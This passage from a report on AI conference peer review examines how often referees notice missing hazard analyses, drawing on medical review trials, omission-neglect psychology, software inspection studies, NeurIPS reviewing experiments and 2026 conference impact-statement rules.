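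The trial papers were also all eventually published. If referees had often spotted missing harms reporting and journals had rejected those papers, the published ones would make review look worse than it is. *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?* (Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues, 2025) eases this concern somewhat because it also examined reviews of rejected manuscripts. Referees who received no special reminder asked for clarification on 13% of ten key reporting items, and they made only slightly more requests on rejected manuscripts than on accepted ones. The 13% is a share of all items, including those that were fine, so it is not a detection rate. In the papers that were later published, authors fixed about half of the items that referees queried.

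Most AI referees also have less knowledge to draw on than medical referees when they judge whether harms are missing. Harms in a trial have already happened to patients, and doctors know roughly what to expect from a type of drug. A hazard analysis is partly a prediction of what strangers will do with a method. Gaps in an existing analysis should therefore be harder to find in AI than in medicine. This matters less when a paper has no analysis and the danger is plain, as with the agent that writes working attacks on software.

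The planted-error experiments suggested that a single referee might report a missing hazard analysis 20% to 35% of the time. That now looks much too high for partial analyses. A panel of two or three referees would probably catch about 10% of the serious gaps in these without a prompt, though anything from 4% to 20% would fit the medical evidence. If a paper says nothing about harm, the result for study limitations suggests that a panel could plausibly catch the omission around 30% of the time, at least where the hazard is easy to imagine.

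## Why is an absence harder to see than a mistake?

When trial reports described harms incompletely, ordinary referees asked about the problem only about a tenth of the time. This may be partly because they lacked time or interest. Another likely cause is that people generally learn and reason less well from what is absent than from what is present.

### Learning from what isn't there

Around 1970 the psychologists Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck at a lighted key that sometimes brought food. For one group, a black dot appeared on the key only in trials with food. For the other, it appeared only in trials without food, so a plain key meant food. Both groups could have predicted the food perfectly, but the first group learned clearly better.

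Later experiments with other species and other rewards gave the same result, and animals that had to learn from a missing feature often learned little or nothing. Psychologists call this asymmetry the feature-positive effect, and in 1980 Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported it in adult humans.

Visual search has a similar asymmetry. People find a circle with a line through it equally quickly however many plain circles surround it. But when they look for the one plain circle among circles with lines, every extra circle slows them down.

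People also tend to give too little weight to absent evidence. In an experiment reported in *Out of sight, out of mind* (2012), students read a case file about a fistfight, and the presence of forensic evidence influenced them more than its absence did. *Missing the Dog That Failed to Bark* (2013) describes how this tendency could mislead a doctor. Bulging eyes are a sign of Basedow's disease, a thyroid disorder, so normal eyes in a thyroid patient point towards a different disorder. A doctor who gives too little weight to absent signs will be less sure of that other diagnosis than the evidence warrants.

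A conference can tell referees that a missing hazard analysis counts against a paper, whereas the pigeons had to discover the rule for themselves. Such a warning seems to help. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, Rassin (2014) found that the feature-positive effect shrank when people knew that the answer to a problem might lie in something absent. It is hard to say how much it would shrink for referees. More than 50 years after the effect was discovered, Rassin still describes it as "ill-studied and ill-understood" in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*.

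Referees have a harder task than the pigeons in another respect. The pigeons had only one dot to track, but a paper leaves out an unlimited number of things, nearly all of them rightly. To notice an omission that matters, a referee needs some idea of what the paper should have included.

### The car that wouldn't start

The best-known experiment on missing items used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the experiment in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the main results.

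College students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many each branch caused.

Two other groups of students saw diagrams with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told them that the categories shown "probably don't cover all possibilities". If these students had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved all the failures from the removed branches into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

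| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | Failures put under "other" | Failures that belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram. It is therefore a test of consistency, and nobody checked it against records of real breakdowns.

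In the first row, the students should have raised "other" from 7.8% to 46.8%, but raised it only to 14.0%. They attributed most of the remaining failures to the causes they could see, raising the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The students in the first row moved 16% of the removed failures into "other", while mechanics with the same diagram moved 41%. With so few mechanics the difference is uncertain, but knowing about cars probably helped. Even so, the mechanics left more than half of the removed failures out of "other", although they almost certainly knew about ignition trouble.

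In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start for any reason. This is the more worrying result for hazard analysis because it suggests that authors can make their work look safer overall by leaving out a hazard.

### Why did the missing causes disappear?

The original explanation was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues sum up the effect of an omission as "out of sight, out of mind." People think of ignition trouble when a diagram shows the ignition system, but without that prompt they think of it too little or not at all.

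Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose a different explanation. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. In five studies, they found that estimates depended on how the possibilities were divided up. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

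Some of the fault-tree results fit this account better than they fit availability. When the researchers split one set of problems into two branches, people blamed those problems for about 30% more failures. Adding detail within a branch made little difference, although it should have brought more examples to mind.

But equal shares can't explain everything in the table. With four categories, an equal share is 25%, so someone who started there and adjusted too little towards 46.8% would end up between the two. All three groups put less than 25% under "other", so they must have believed that the unlisted causes were rare. Availability could explain that belief, and so could trust in the diagram, if people assumed that it left out only minor problems. Some people may also have filed a removed cause under a neighbouring branch, for example by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem.

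The dispute is still open. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated a related experiment and found evidence that judgements depend on the categories offered, though the effect varied more with context than they had expected.

The explanations mostly imply that the authors' list of risks limits what a referee worries about. Suppose the paper on the vulnerability-finding agent has a section on risks with three headings: false reports to maintainers, computing costs and errors in the agent's output. The referee might forget about criminals, spread attention over those headings or trust the authors to have listed what matters. Trust would be the easiest of the three to correct, because a conference could warn referees that authors' lists are often incomplete. But people who got a similar warning with the car diagram still allowed too little for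 what was missing.

Encouragingly, the experiment also found that people judged a branch about the same whether it was only named or described in detail. A referee might therefore need to see only the words "criminal use" to start thinking about it.

One important difference between the two tasks is that the students and mechanics estimated percentages, and nobody asked them what was missing from the diagram. If asked, a mechanic would surely have mentioned the ignition. The experiment shows what happens when people use an incomplete list for another purpose, which is how most referees encounter a paper's discussion of harm.

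### Silence can look safer than candour

Consumer researchers have found similar behaviour, which they call omission neglect. Shoppers who judge a single product often form strong, confident opinions even when they lack important facts about it. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, add that noticing a gap doesn't always solve the problem, because people often fill it with a guess that makes them more confident. A referee who notices that a paper doesn't discuss misuse could likewise guess that the authors considered it and found nothing worth reporting.

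According to *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, people are also more likely to notice missing information when they are judging something near or thinking concretely. A question about "societal impact" encourages abstract thinking about effects that may be years away. Asking who could use this code next month, and for what, would probably reveal more gaps.

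Authors who do discuss hazards may be worse off for it. Slovic and colleagues argue that talking about an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine and so makes it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. In their example, an engineer defends a nuclear waste site by going through all the improbable ways radioactivity could escape, and the audience may leave thinking they had no idea so much could go wrong. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, soon regretted raising its hypothetical risks in public.

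If referees react like that audience, a paper with a careful hazard analysis will attract more objections than a paper without one. There is slight evidence of this in medicine, where referees in the COBPeer study queried harms reporting more often when it was complete. Authors who expected such a reaction would have a reason to leave hazards out of their papers.

### How software reviewers find missing requirements

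Software engineers have studied the inspection of requirements specifications, a task much closer to refereeing. A requirements specification sets out what a program must do, and a team often writes one before writing the program. In an inspection, several reviewers separately read the specification for faults, including wrong or missing requirements, and then meet to combine their findings.

For *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili put 48 graduate students into 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, using some combination of three methods. In the ad hoc method, reviewers searched however they liked. In the checklist method, they had a general list of things to look for. In the scenario method, each team member followed a specific procedure for finding one class of fault.

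Reviewers who used scenarios found the most faults. They did better on the faults their own scenario targeted and no worse on the rest. Checklists were no better than reading without a method. Basili, Green and colleagues put the advantage of the scenarios at about 35% in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. One of the three scenarios targeted ambiguous or missing information, but the 35% covers faults of every kind, so the gain for missing information alone could have been larger or smaller.

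The detection rates in such experiments may overstate how well reviewers find omissions. In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues reused specifications from the earlier work and explain that the faults were genuine mistakes, not planted ones. The researchers had found 42 in a specification for a water-level monitor and 26 in one for a car's cruise control. Those counts would leave out any missing requirement that the researchers had also overlooked, so missing it would not lower a reviewer's detection rate.

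Basili and colleagues later tested a related method with professional developers at NASA, this time with planted defects, including 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine. The developers first inspected documents in their usual way. They then learned to read as a designer, a tester or a user would, and inspected different documents. The researchers combined individual results into simulated teams with one reader of each type, and these teams found significantly more of the defects. Everyone used the usual method first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

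The tester's instructions help explain why such a method could work for omissions. The reader has to devise a test for each requirement, and the first question is whether the document contains all the information needed to do so. Suppose a specification requires a cash machine to refuse a wrong PIN but doesn't set how many attempts a customer gets. Someone just reading it may not notice the gap, but someone writing a test for repeated wrong PINs gets stuck because they can't tell what the machine should do next.

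A referee could read the vulnerability paper the same way, by imagining being a criminal who has just downloaded the agent and deciding what to do first. The referee would then need to know which software the agent can attack and whether anyone has warned its maintainers, and would easily notice if either detail was missing from the paper.

The inspection studies also cast some doubt on discussion as a remedy. Porter and colleagues found that team meetings produced no net improvement. Teams found some new faults when they met but failed to report others that a member had already found. McCarthy and colleagues describe mixed results from industry. At AT&T, about 5% of the faults in one set of 20 inspections were first found at the meeting, compared with 33% in a later set of more than 100. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that some of the faults found at meetings came from rereading the material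 rather than discussing it. At a conference, the faults lost in discussion may matter more than the new ones found, especially when only one referee has noticed that a hazard analysis is missing.

### What would a complete hazard analysis include?

In each of these experiments, the researchers could compare the answers with a reference, such as the full car diagram or a list of known faults. A referee checking whether a hazard analysis is complete has no such reference. The closest substitute is an expert's own list of hazards, but experts in older and better-funded fields have left out important hazards.

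Slovic and colleagues collected examples of overlooked hazards. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise.

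The paper on the vulnerability-finding agent could omit similar hazards. It might describe two safeguards that rely on the same model to recognise a malicious request, without noting that one trick could defeat both. It might also omit the risk that maintainers who get a clean report from the agent stop checking their software themselves. To notice either omission, a referee has to understand how the whole system works, including the people around it.

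Past experience is an unreliable guide to which hazards a paper should cover. The geographer Robert Kates found that people who manage land on flood plains treat the worst recent flood as roughly the worst that can happen. Referees who know of a few well-publicised cases of AI misuse may likewise check only for those.

More money and expertise do not guarantee a complete list of hazards either. The US government spent millions of dollars on its Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a serious nuclear accident. Official reviewers later praised the study's advances but were certain that it had understated the uncertainty in its results. The physicist John Holdren went further, arguing that nuclear plants are so complex that a safety analysis may well contain a serious error, and that this possibility makes a tiny calculated probability of an accident meaningless. His argument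 is a fair objection to a paper that calls the risk of a new AI method negligible based on a short list of hazards, though it may be too pessimistic about nuclear engineering, where some components have long failure records.

Other omissions are much easier to avoid. In 1980, according to Slovic and colleagues, engineers typically did not calculate the probability that a new dam would fail, even though about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled. The failure rate was already known, so spotting the gap took no imagination, and a list of standard questions would have been enough.

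### Which omissions can a referee see?

A missing section is the easiest kind of omission to see because the referee only has to remember to look for it, and a warning or a question on the review form can remind them. The earlier estimate of a 30% or so chance that review catches a complete lack of hazard analysis still seems reasonable when the hazard is obvious. A reminder could raise that chance considerably, though it would help less when the hazard is not obvious.

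A standard item is one that people in the field already know to ask about, such as criminal use or the number of likely attackers. When one is missing, referees without help will tend to follow the paper's headings, which fits well with the estimate of about 10% from medical trials. Review can probably improve most on this kind of omission. The fault-tree results suggest that naming an item can be enough to make people consider it, and the software experiments suggest that a specific search procedure works better than a general checklist. For AI, somebody would first have to write the list of items.

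Ordinary review can't reliably find a hazard that the authors failed to imagine. A referee with an unusual background, such as years of maintaining the kind of software that the agent attacks, will sometimes catch one. Nobody can measure how often this happens, because nobody has a list of the hazards that everyone overlooked, but the rate is presumably well below 10%. More referees would help only if they knew different things, and three machine-learning researchers reading a paper by a fourth are likely to overlook many of the same hazards.

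## Do referees agree, and does adding more of them help?

A larger panel helps less when its members tend to overlook the same hazards. Most research on referee agreement measures whether referees like the same papers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### How often do referees like the same papers?

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. In the studies that reported kappa, it averaged 0.17, not far above the 0 expected by chance. For most of the other studies, they used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. It averaged 0.34, so about two thirds of the variation came from referees disagreeing about the same paper.

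Even these figures may be too high. Studies that included more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when they found high agreement. Neither the academic field nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference to agreement.

Some researchers think kappa understates agreement between referees when most judgements fall into one category. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had pairs of scientists judge whether 908 criticisms taken from reviews were correct. The pairs agreed on 86% of them, but kappa was only 0.28. A statistic less sensitive to lopsided categories gave 0.82. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of a German journal, raises the same objection to kappa. By an alternative statistic, the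 journal's referees agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

The complaint that kappa is too harsh is reasonable for overall verdicts. But a harsh measure is useful when the fault is rare, because raw agreement then comes mostly from papers that neither referee flags.

### When NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They chose 170 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees of referees and area chairs. The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The 2021 committees did not know that a second committee was reviewing the same paper.

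| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts above | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, a fresh set of referees would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. In 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, modestly better than the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random. Many of these disagreements were close calls. If we ignore those over papers that an area chair had marked as able to go either way, the rate falls to 16%.

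Both kappas are about twice the average that Bornmann and colleagues found, probably because a committee pools and discusses several opinions. The individual scores were much noisier. After Cortes and Lawrence adjusted for some referees being harsher than others in general, about half of the remaining variation still came from opinions that a paper's other referees did not share.

No conference appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, growth to 21,575 submissions made reviewing noisier, but the chairs report no new measurement. The best recent substitute is *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), which modelled public scores from nine years of ICLR reviews and estimated that two committees would disagree on roughly 20% to 25% of papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no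 in science* (2026) includes a simpler comparison based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent referees agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Huang also estimated that going from two referees per paper to four would cut disagreement at ICLR 2025 from 30% to 24%. The model is probably somewhat optimistic, since it predicted 22% disagreement for NeurIPS 2021 with four referees, and the actual figure among papers that were not withdrawn was 27%. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions in the model closed most of that gap. Part of the inconsistency may therefore arise in the area chairs' decisions, and adding referees would not reduce that part.

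### Agreement is not detection

Suppose two referees read the paper on the vulnerability-finding agent. One recommends rejection because the paper compares the agent with weak rivals. The other likes the experiments and recommends acceptance, but asks why the paper never mentions criminals. The referees disagree about the verdict and share no criticism, but together they have told the area chair about two real faults. If both had praised the experiments and said nothing about criminals, they would have agreed and missed the hazard.

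Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that accepted papers according to how many references they cite would be consistent without being correct. Language models may be consistent partly because they make the same criticisms as each other. *APRES* (2026) describes committees of models that reach more consistent decisions than human committees do. In Kim and colleagues' study of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, criticisms from two different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human referees.

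That 3% compares every criticism by one referee with every criticism by the other, so it is bound to be low. The second referee repeated about 26% of the points the first had made, which is a more useful figure. If every paper had a fixed set of faults, all equally easy to find, and referees searched independently, this share would also be the second referee's detection rate. It is close to the 29% detection rate for the BMJ's planted errors.

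The match may be a coincidence, because many of the criticisms were matters of judgement and the papers came from other fields. Some faults are also easier to spot than others, and two referees overlap mostly on the obvious ones, so 26% is probably too high for the less obvious ones.

The 2021 experiment gives direct but thin evidence that a second committee can catch what the first one missed. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received answers about 99. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Other splits came from honest differences over how much a contribution or a weakness mattered. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work too close to the paper's own.

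The programme chairs accepted a paper that only one committee had accepted, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws, all of which would have appeared at the conference if the more favourable committee alone had reviewed them. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These are few cases for 882 papers reviewed twice, but they exclude serious flaws that led both committees to reject a paper and flaws that both missed.

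Area chairs, as well as extra referees, can give a paper a second look. The NeurIPS chairs say that in 2025, after authors had replied, some area chairs found significant problems in papers that referees had rated highly. Some of those papers were rejected as a result.

### What would extra referees catch?

If a referee reports a fault with probability p, the probability of missing it is 1 − p. When k referees work independently, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one reports it is therefore

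1 − (1 − p)^k

The average referee in the BMJ trial reported 2.58 of nine major errors, so p, the chance that a referee reports a given error, is about 0.287. If referees catch errors independently, three would together catch 1 − 0.713³, or 64%, of the errors, and five would catch more than 80%.

The formula predicts much worse results for harms reporting. Panels averaging 2.5 referees caught 9.9% of the gaps, which works out to about 4% per referee. At that rate, a panel of ten would catch 34%, and a conference would need 39 referees per paper to catch 80%. NeurIPS had 20,518 referees for its 21,575 papers in 2025, so each would have had to write 41 reviews.

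These results depend on counting a single report as a catch, even if nobody acts on it. They also depend on referees writing their reviews without seeing one another's and working as hard on a large panel as on a small one. Equal effort is doubtful, because a referee who knows that nine others are reading the same paper may well skim it. The harms calculation also treats panels of different sizes as if each had 2.5 members.

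Some of the BMJ's referees were far more thorough than others, but if a conference draws its panels at random, the formula still gives the right average for any particular fault, with p as the average across referees. The formula fails when some faults are harder to catch than others. In the extreme case, every referee sees the same 29% of faults and nobody sees the rest, so a hundred referees catch no more than one does.

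### Allowing for shared blind spots

Referees' misses presumably fall somewhere between that extreme and complete independence. Most referees might notice a missing hazard analysis in a paper on automated hacking, while nearly all might miss one in a paper on a subtler danger. Their misses would then cluster on the same papers, even if each referee read them independently.

A standard way to describe such clustering is the beta-binomial model. It gives each fault its own p, drawn at random from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average p is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two referees' reports is 1 / (a + b + 1). The probability that all k referees miss a fault is the product of k fractions:

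b / (a + b) × (b + 1) / (a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1) / (a + b + k − 1)

For the BMJ's average detection rate of 0.287 and a correlation of 0.3 between referees, the beta distribution's parameters are about 0.67 for a and 1.66 for b. The chance that all three referees miss a fault is then 0.713 × 0.799 × 0.846, or 0.48. The panel therefore catches about 52% of the faults, compared with 64% if the referees were independent.

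Each added referee catches a smaller share of the remaining faults, because the faults that earlier referees missed are harder than average. The first referee misses 71% of faults, the second misses 80% of those the first missed, and the third misses 85% of those both missed.

| Referees | Independent | Correlation 0.17 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 46% | 43% |
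| 3 | 64% | 57% | 52% |
| 5 | 82% | 70% | 62% |
| 10 | 97% | 84% | 74% |
| Number needed to catch 80% | 5 | 8 | 16 |

Nobody has measured this correlation for missing hazard analyses. In the model, it equals the kappa between two interchangeable referees, so the table includes 0.17, the average kappa found by Bornmann and colleagues. That figure is for agreement on overall merit, and agreement about a specific omission could be higher or lower. The 0.3 is an assumption, chosen to represent a fairly strong shared blind spot. The shape of the beta distribution is also an assumption, and it matters more for large panels than for panels of two or three.

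If referees are going to miss most faults, it is better for them to miss different ones, so the low agreement that editors tend to treat as a defect can help. At the same average detection rate, a higher kappa would make a second and third referee less useful.

For harms reporting, adding referees already helps little, and clustering makes it help even less. If the correlation there were also 0.3, and panels of two and three still caught 9.9% of gaps, ten referees would catch about 20% instead of 34%. Reaching 80% would take more than a million. That figure is not a reliable estimate, because it depends on how the curve behaves very close to zero, but it does mean that if most referees cannot spot most of these gaps, recruiting more of them is not a realistic solution.

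The earlier estimates for AI papers were that a whole panel has about a 30% chance of noticing that an obvious hazard analysis is entirely absent, and a 10% chance of noticing serious gaps in an existing one. A second, independent panel would raise these chances to 51% and 19%. The gains would be smaller if the two panels shared blind spots.

### More referees, or different ones?

Adding referees also adds false alarms. The hypothetical referee from the start of this report flagged 30% of papers with the fault and 5% of papers without it. When a fifth of papers had the fault, 60% of that referee's flags were correct. If a panel flags a paper whenever any of its referees does, three such referees working independently would catch 66% of the faults, and 54% of the flagged papers would have the fault. Ten would catch 97%, but they would also flag 40% of the sound papers, and only 38% of the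 flagged papers would have the fault.

A larger panel can also dilute a correct objection. Huang could predict most accept and reject decisions from the average and the spread of a paper's scores. Suppose one referee notices the missing analysis and gives the paper a 3 while everyone else gives it a 6. The average falls by one point on a panel of three, but by only 0.3 on a panel of ten. The larger panel is more likely to include someone who notices, but that person has less influence over the average. To prevent this dilution, an area chair would have to consider the objection separately from the scores.

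Choosing referees who differ from one another takes less effort than recruiting more. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who argue that a panel with a generalist and a specialist may agree less but judge better. Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing*, tested a version of this idea with reviews from ICML 2020. Most papers had three or more referees, so the researchers could compare a similar pair with a dissimilar pair on the same paper. Pairs who worked on different topics, had different seniority or belonged to different publication networks together covered more aspects of the paper. Pairs from different organisations repeated each other less, but the researchers found no evidence that they covered more. Pairing referees from different regions of the world made no clear difference to coverage or repetition.

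The study is only indirect evidence about missing hazards. Goyal and colleagues measured coverage with software that checked which standard aspects of a paper the reviews discussed, such as originality and clarity, and how much of the paper's abstract they touched on. Raising a danger missing from the paper would add little to either measure. Referees' backgrounds may also have little effect in general. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they linked to agreement, including similarity, experience and expertise, had small effects.

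A conference can control what it asks referees to do more directly than how they think. The software inspections described earlier suggest that these instructions matter, since reviewers who each followed a procedure for one class of fault found more faults than reviewers with a general checklist. Referees who divide the work can even catch more than the formula for independent referees predicts. If three referees each caught 29% of a paper's faults with no overlap, they would catch 86% together, compared with 64% if they searched independently. Real referees would not divide the faults so neatly, and one who concentrates on hazards might miss a flawed proof.

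The natural way to divide the work is to make one referee on the panel responsible for checking whether a hazard analysis is missing. If that referee caught half of the missing analyses and the other two each caught 4% without a prompt, the panel would catch 54%, compared with 12% for three unprompted referees. The 50% is invented, but it doesn't have to be accurate for a dedicated referee to be the better choice, because matching that one person would take 17 unprompted referees even if their misses were fully independent.

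## What do AI conferences require, and what do authors write?

A referee checking for a missing hazard analysis needs to know which papers must contain one. No major AI conference specifies this in its rules. The conferences ask for something looser, usually a discussion of societal impact or risk, and they all make it easy for authors to provide less than that.

### From a statement to a checklist

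In 2020 the NeurIPS programme chairs required every paper to include a broader impact section covering the work's good and bad consequences for society. Authors whose work was theoretical or very general could write that the section did not apply.

The requirement lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) describes how the next year's chairs surveyed authors, looked at what other fields did and concluded that researchers wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The chairs replaced the section with a checklist on good research practice. It asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts, but they were no longer required to do so.

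In 2023 NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics that lists harms authors should consider, including physical injury, security vulnerabilities, surveillance and fraud. ICML has required an impact statement since at least 2024. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. Its Responsible NLP Checklist is based partly on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

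### What authors wrote in 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write a broader impact statement, and Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about one paragraph for benefits and harms together. The shortest statements said only "Not applicable". The longest was 4,337 words, in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

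About 10% of the papers had a statement that amounted to opting out. Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones themselves. They found 74 of those hard to classify, so the share could be from 7% to 11%, depending on how those 74 are counted.

As one would expect, papers on theory opted out most often, at a quarter, compared with 2% of papers on applications. But authors did not always write more in fields with better-known dangers. Statements in computer vision, the field behind facial recognition, averaged 166 words, while those in health averaged 265.

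Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This is a crude measure, since an author who denies any negative impact adds to the negative count. Still, the difference fits their view that authors had a reason to play down harms and little reason to think hard about them. They also found that some authors investigated the ethical issues thoroughly.

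Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read a sample of 300 statements more closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of that study, the statements varied in how specific and how certain they were about consequences, and some authors recommended ways to reduce harm. Some papers therefore included parts of a hazard analysis even though NeurIPS had not asked for one. Neither study compared the statements with an independent list of each paper's hazards, so neither shows how many papers left out an important hazard.

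### The rules in 2026

| Conference | What authors must provide | What they can leave out | Some grounds for desk rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist of 16 questions, with a short justification for each answer | A discussion of negative impacts, if they explain why | No checklist; too many pages; authors' names revealed |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement in its own section | Any specific impact, if they consider the impacts well established | Breaking the call for papers, which includes the impact statement; too many pages; names revealed |
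| ICLR 2027 | A statement on their use of AI tools; confirmation that they have read the Code of Ethics | The ethics statement | Too many pages; names revealed; no qualified author registered as a referee |
| ACL conferences | The Responsible NLP Checklist, including a question on risks | A discussion of risks; a separate section on ethics | Incorrect or misleading checklist answers |

The ICLR rules here are for the 2027 conference because its papers were due in September 2026. ICLR had the same optional ethics statement the year before.

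On its checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A", and "N/A" here means that the work has no societal impact. NeurIPS expects authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use. For example, an author who improves image generators could reasonably mention fake videos, but the inventor of a general method for training neural networks need not. Authors should also consider what happens when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it. A separate question covers safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse.

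By these standards, the paper on the vulnerability-finding agent should mention criminals, although its authors could still answer "No" with a short explanation.

ICML requires a statement but asks for less in it. If a paper's implications are familiar ones for machine learning research, authors may copy a stock text, which ends by saying that the work has many possible consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether their paper needs more than this and reminds them that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review.

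ICML supplies the stock text, a bare denial, which seemed the hardest kind of failure for a referee to challenge. Authors risk more by omitting the statement than by including one with no content. ICML warns in its call for papers that it will reject non-conforming papers without review, although its *Peer-review Ethics* describes such violations only as possible grounds for rejection.

At ICLR, authors who know of no ethics issue in their paper don't have to write anything about ethics. Those who see a potential issue "should consider" a statement of up to one page. This leaves the decision to the people who may have overlooked the hazard. If they think their work is harmless, they can give the referee no statement without breaking any rule.

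ICLR has an advantage over NeurIPS and ICML because its authors can upload a revised paper during the public discussion, which lasts about two weeks. A referee who asks for a hazard analysis can therefore read it before the decision, instead of relying on a promise to add it later.

NeurIPS is stricter about datasets. For its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, it required a machine-readable description of every new dataset and desk-rejected papers that clearly lacked a valid one. Referees check whether the description covers topics such as known biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. They report empty or placeholder text to the area chair, and NeurIPS may reject the paper for it. ICML offers its authors similarly empty wording to use.

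### What should a referee do about a "no"?

NeurIPS repeats to referees its rule that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. It explains that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about their work's limits and potential negative impact. It also encourages referees to consider whether anything critical is missing and to tell the authors.

There is a good case for this policy. If answering "no" led to rejection, authors would learn to answer "yes" and point to a sentence written only to justify that answer. The policy may also protect authors who describe a danger, since they might otherwise attract more objections than authors who don't mention one.

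One team writes that criminals could use its agent, which gives referees information about a hazard. Another team is also candid when it admits on the checklist that its paper doesn't discuss misuse, but this only confirms that the information is missing. If neither answer affects the decision, the second team has little reason to do the extra work of analyzing misuse.

NeurIPS could be stricter about the societal impact question without abandoning the policy, because it is already stricter about other questions. In its checklist, it warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably on the question of whether the paper's main claims match its results. There is a similar warning about reproducibility for papers with experiments. The societal impact question has no such warning.

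But NeurIPS also lists a failure to discuss dual use as a clear ethics concern that can justify revision or even rejection. A referee can follow both instructions by ignoring the "no" itself but objecting that a dangerous method needs a discussion of misuse. Still, a hurried referee is more likely to remember the lenient advice about "no" answers, because it appears in the main guidance and again at the top of the review form, while the dual-use example is in a note at the end of the form.

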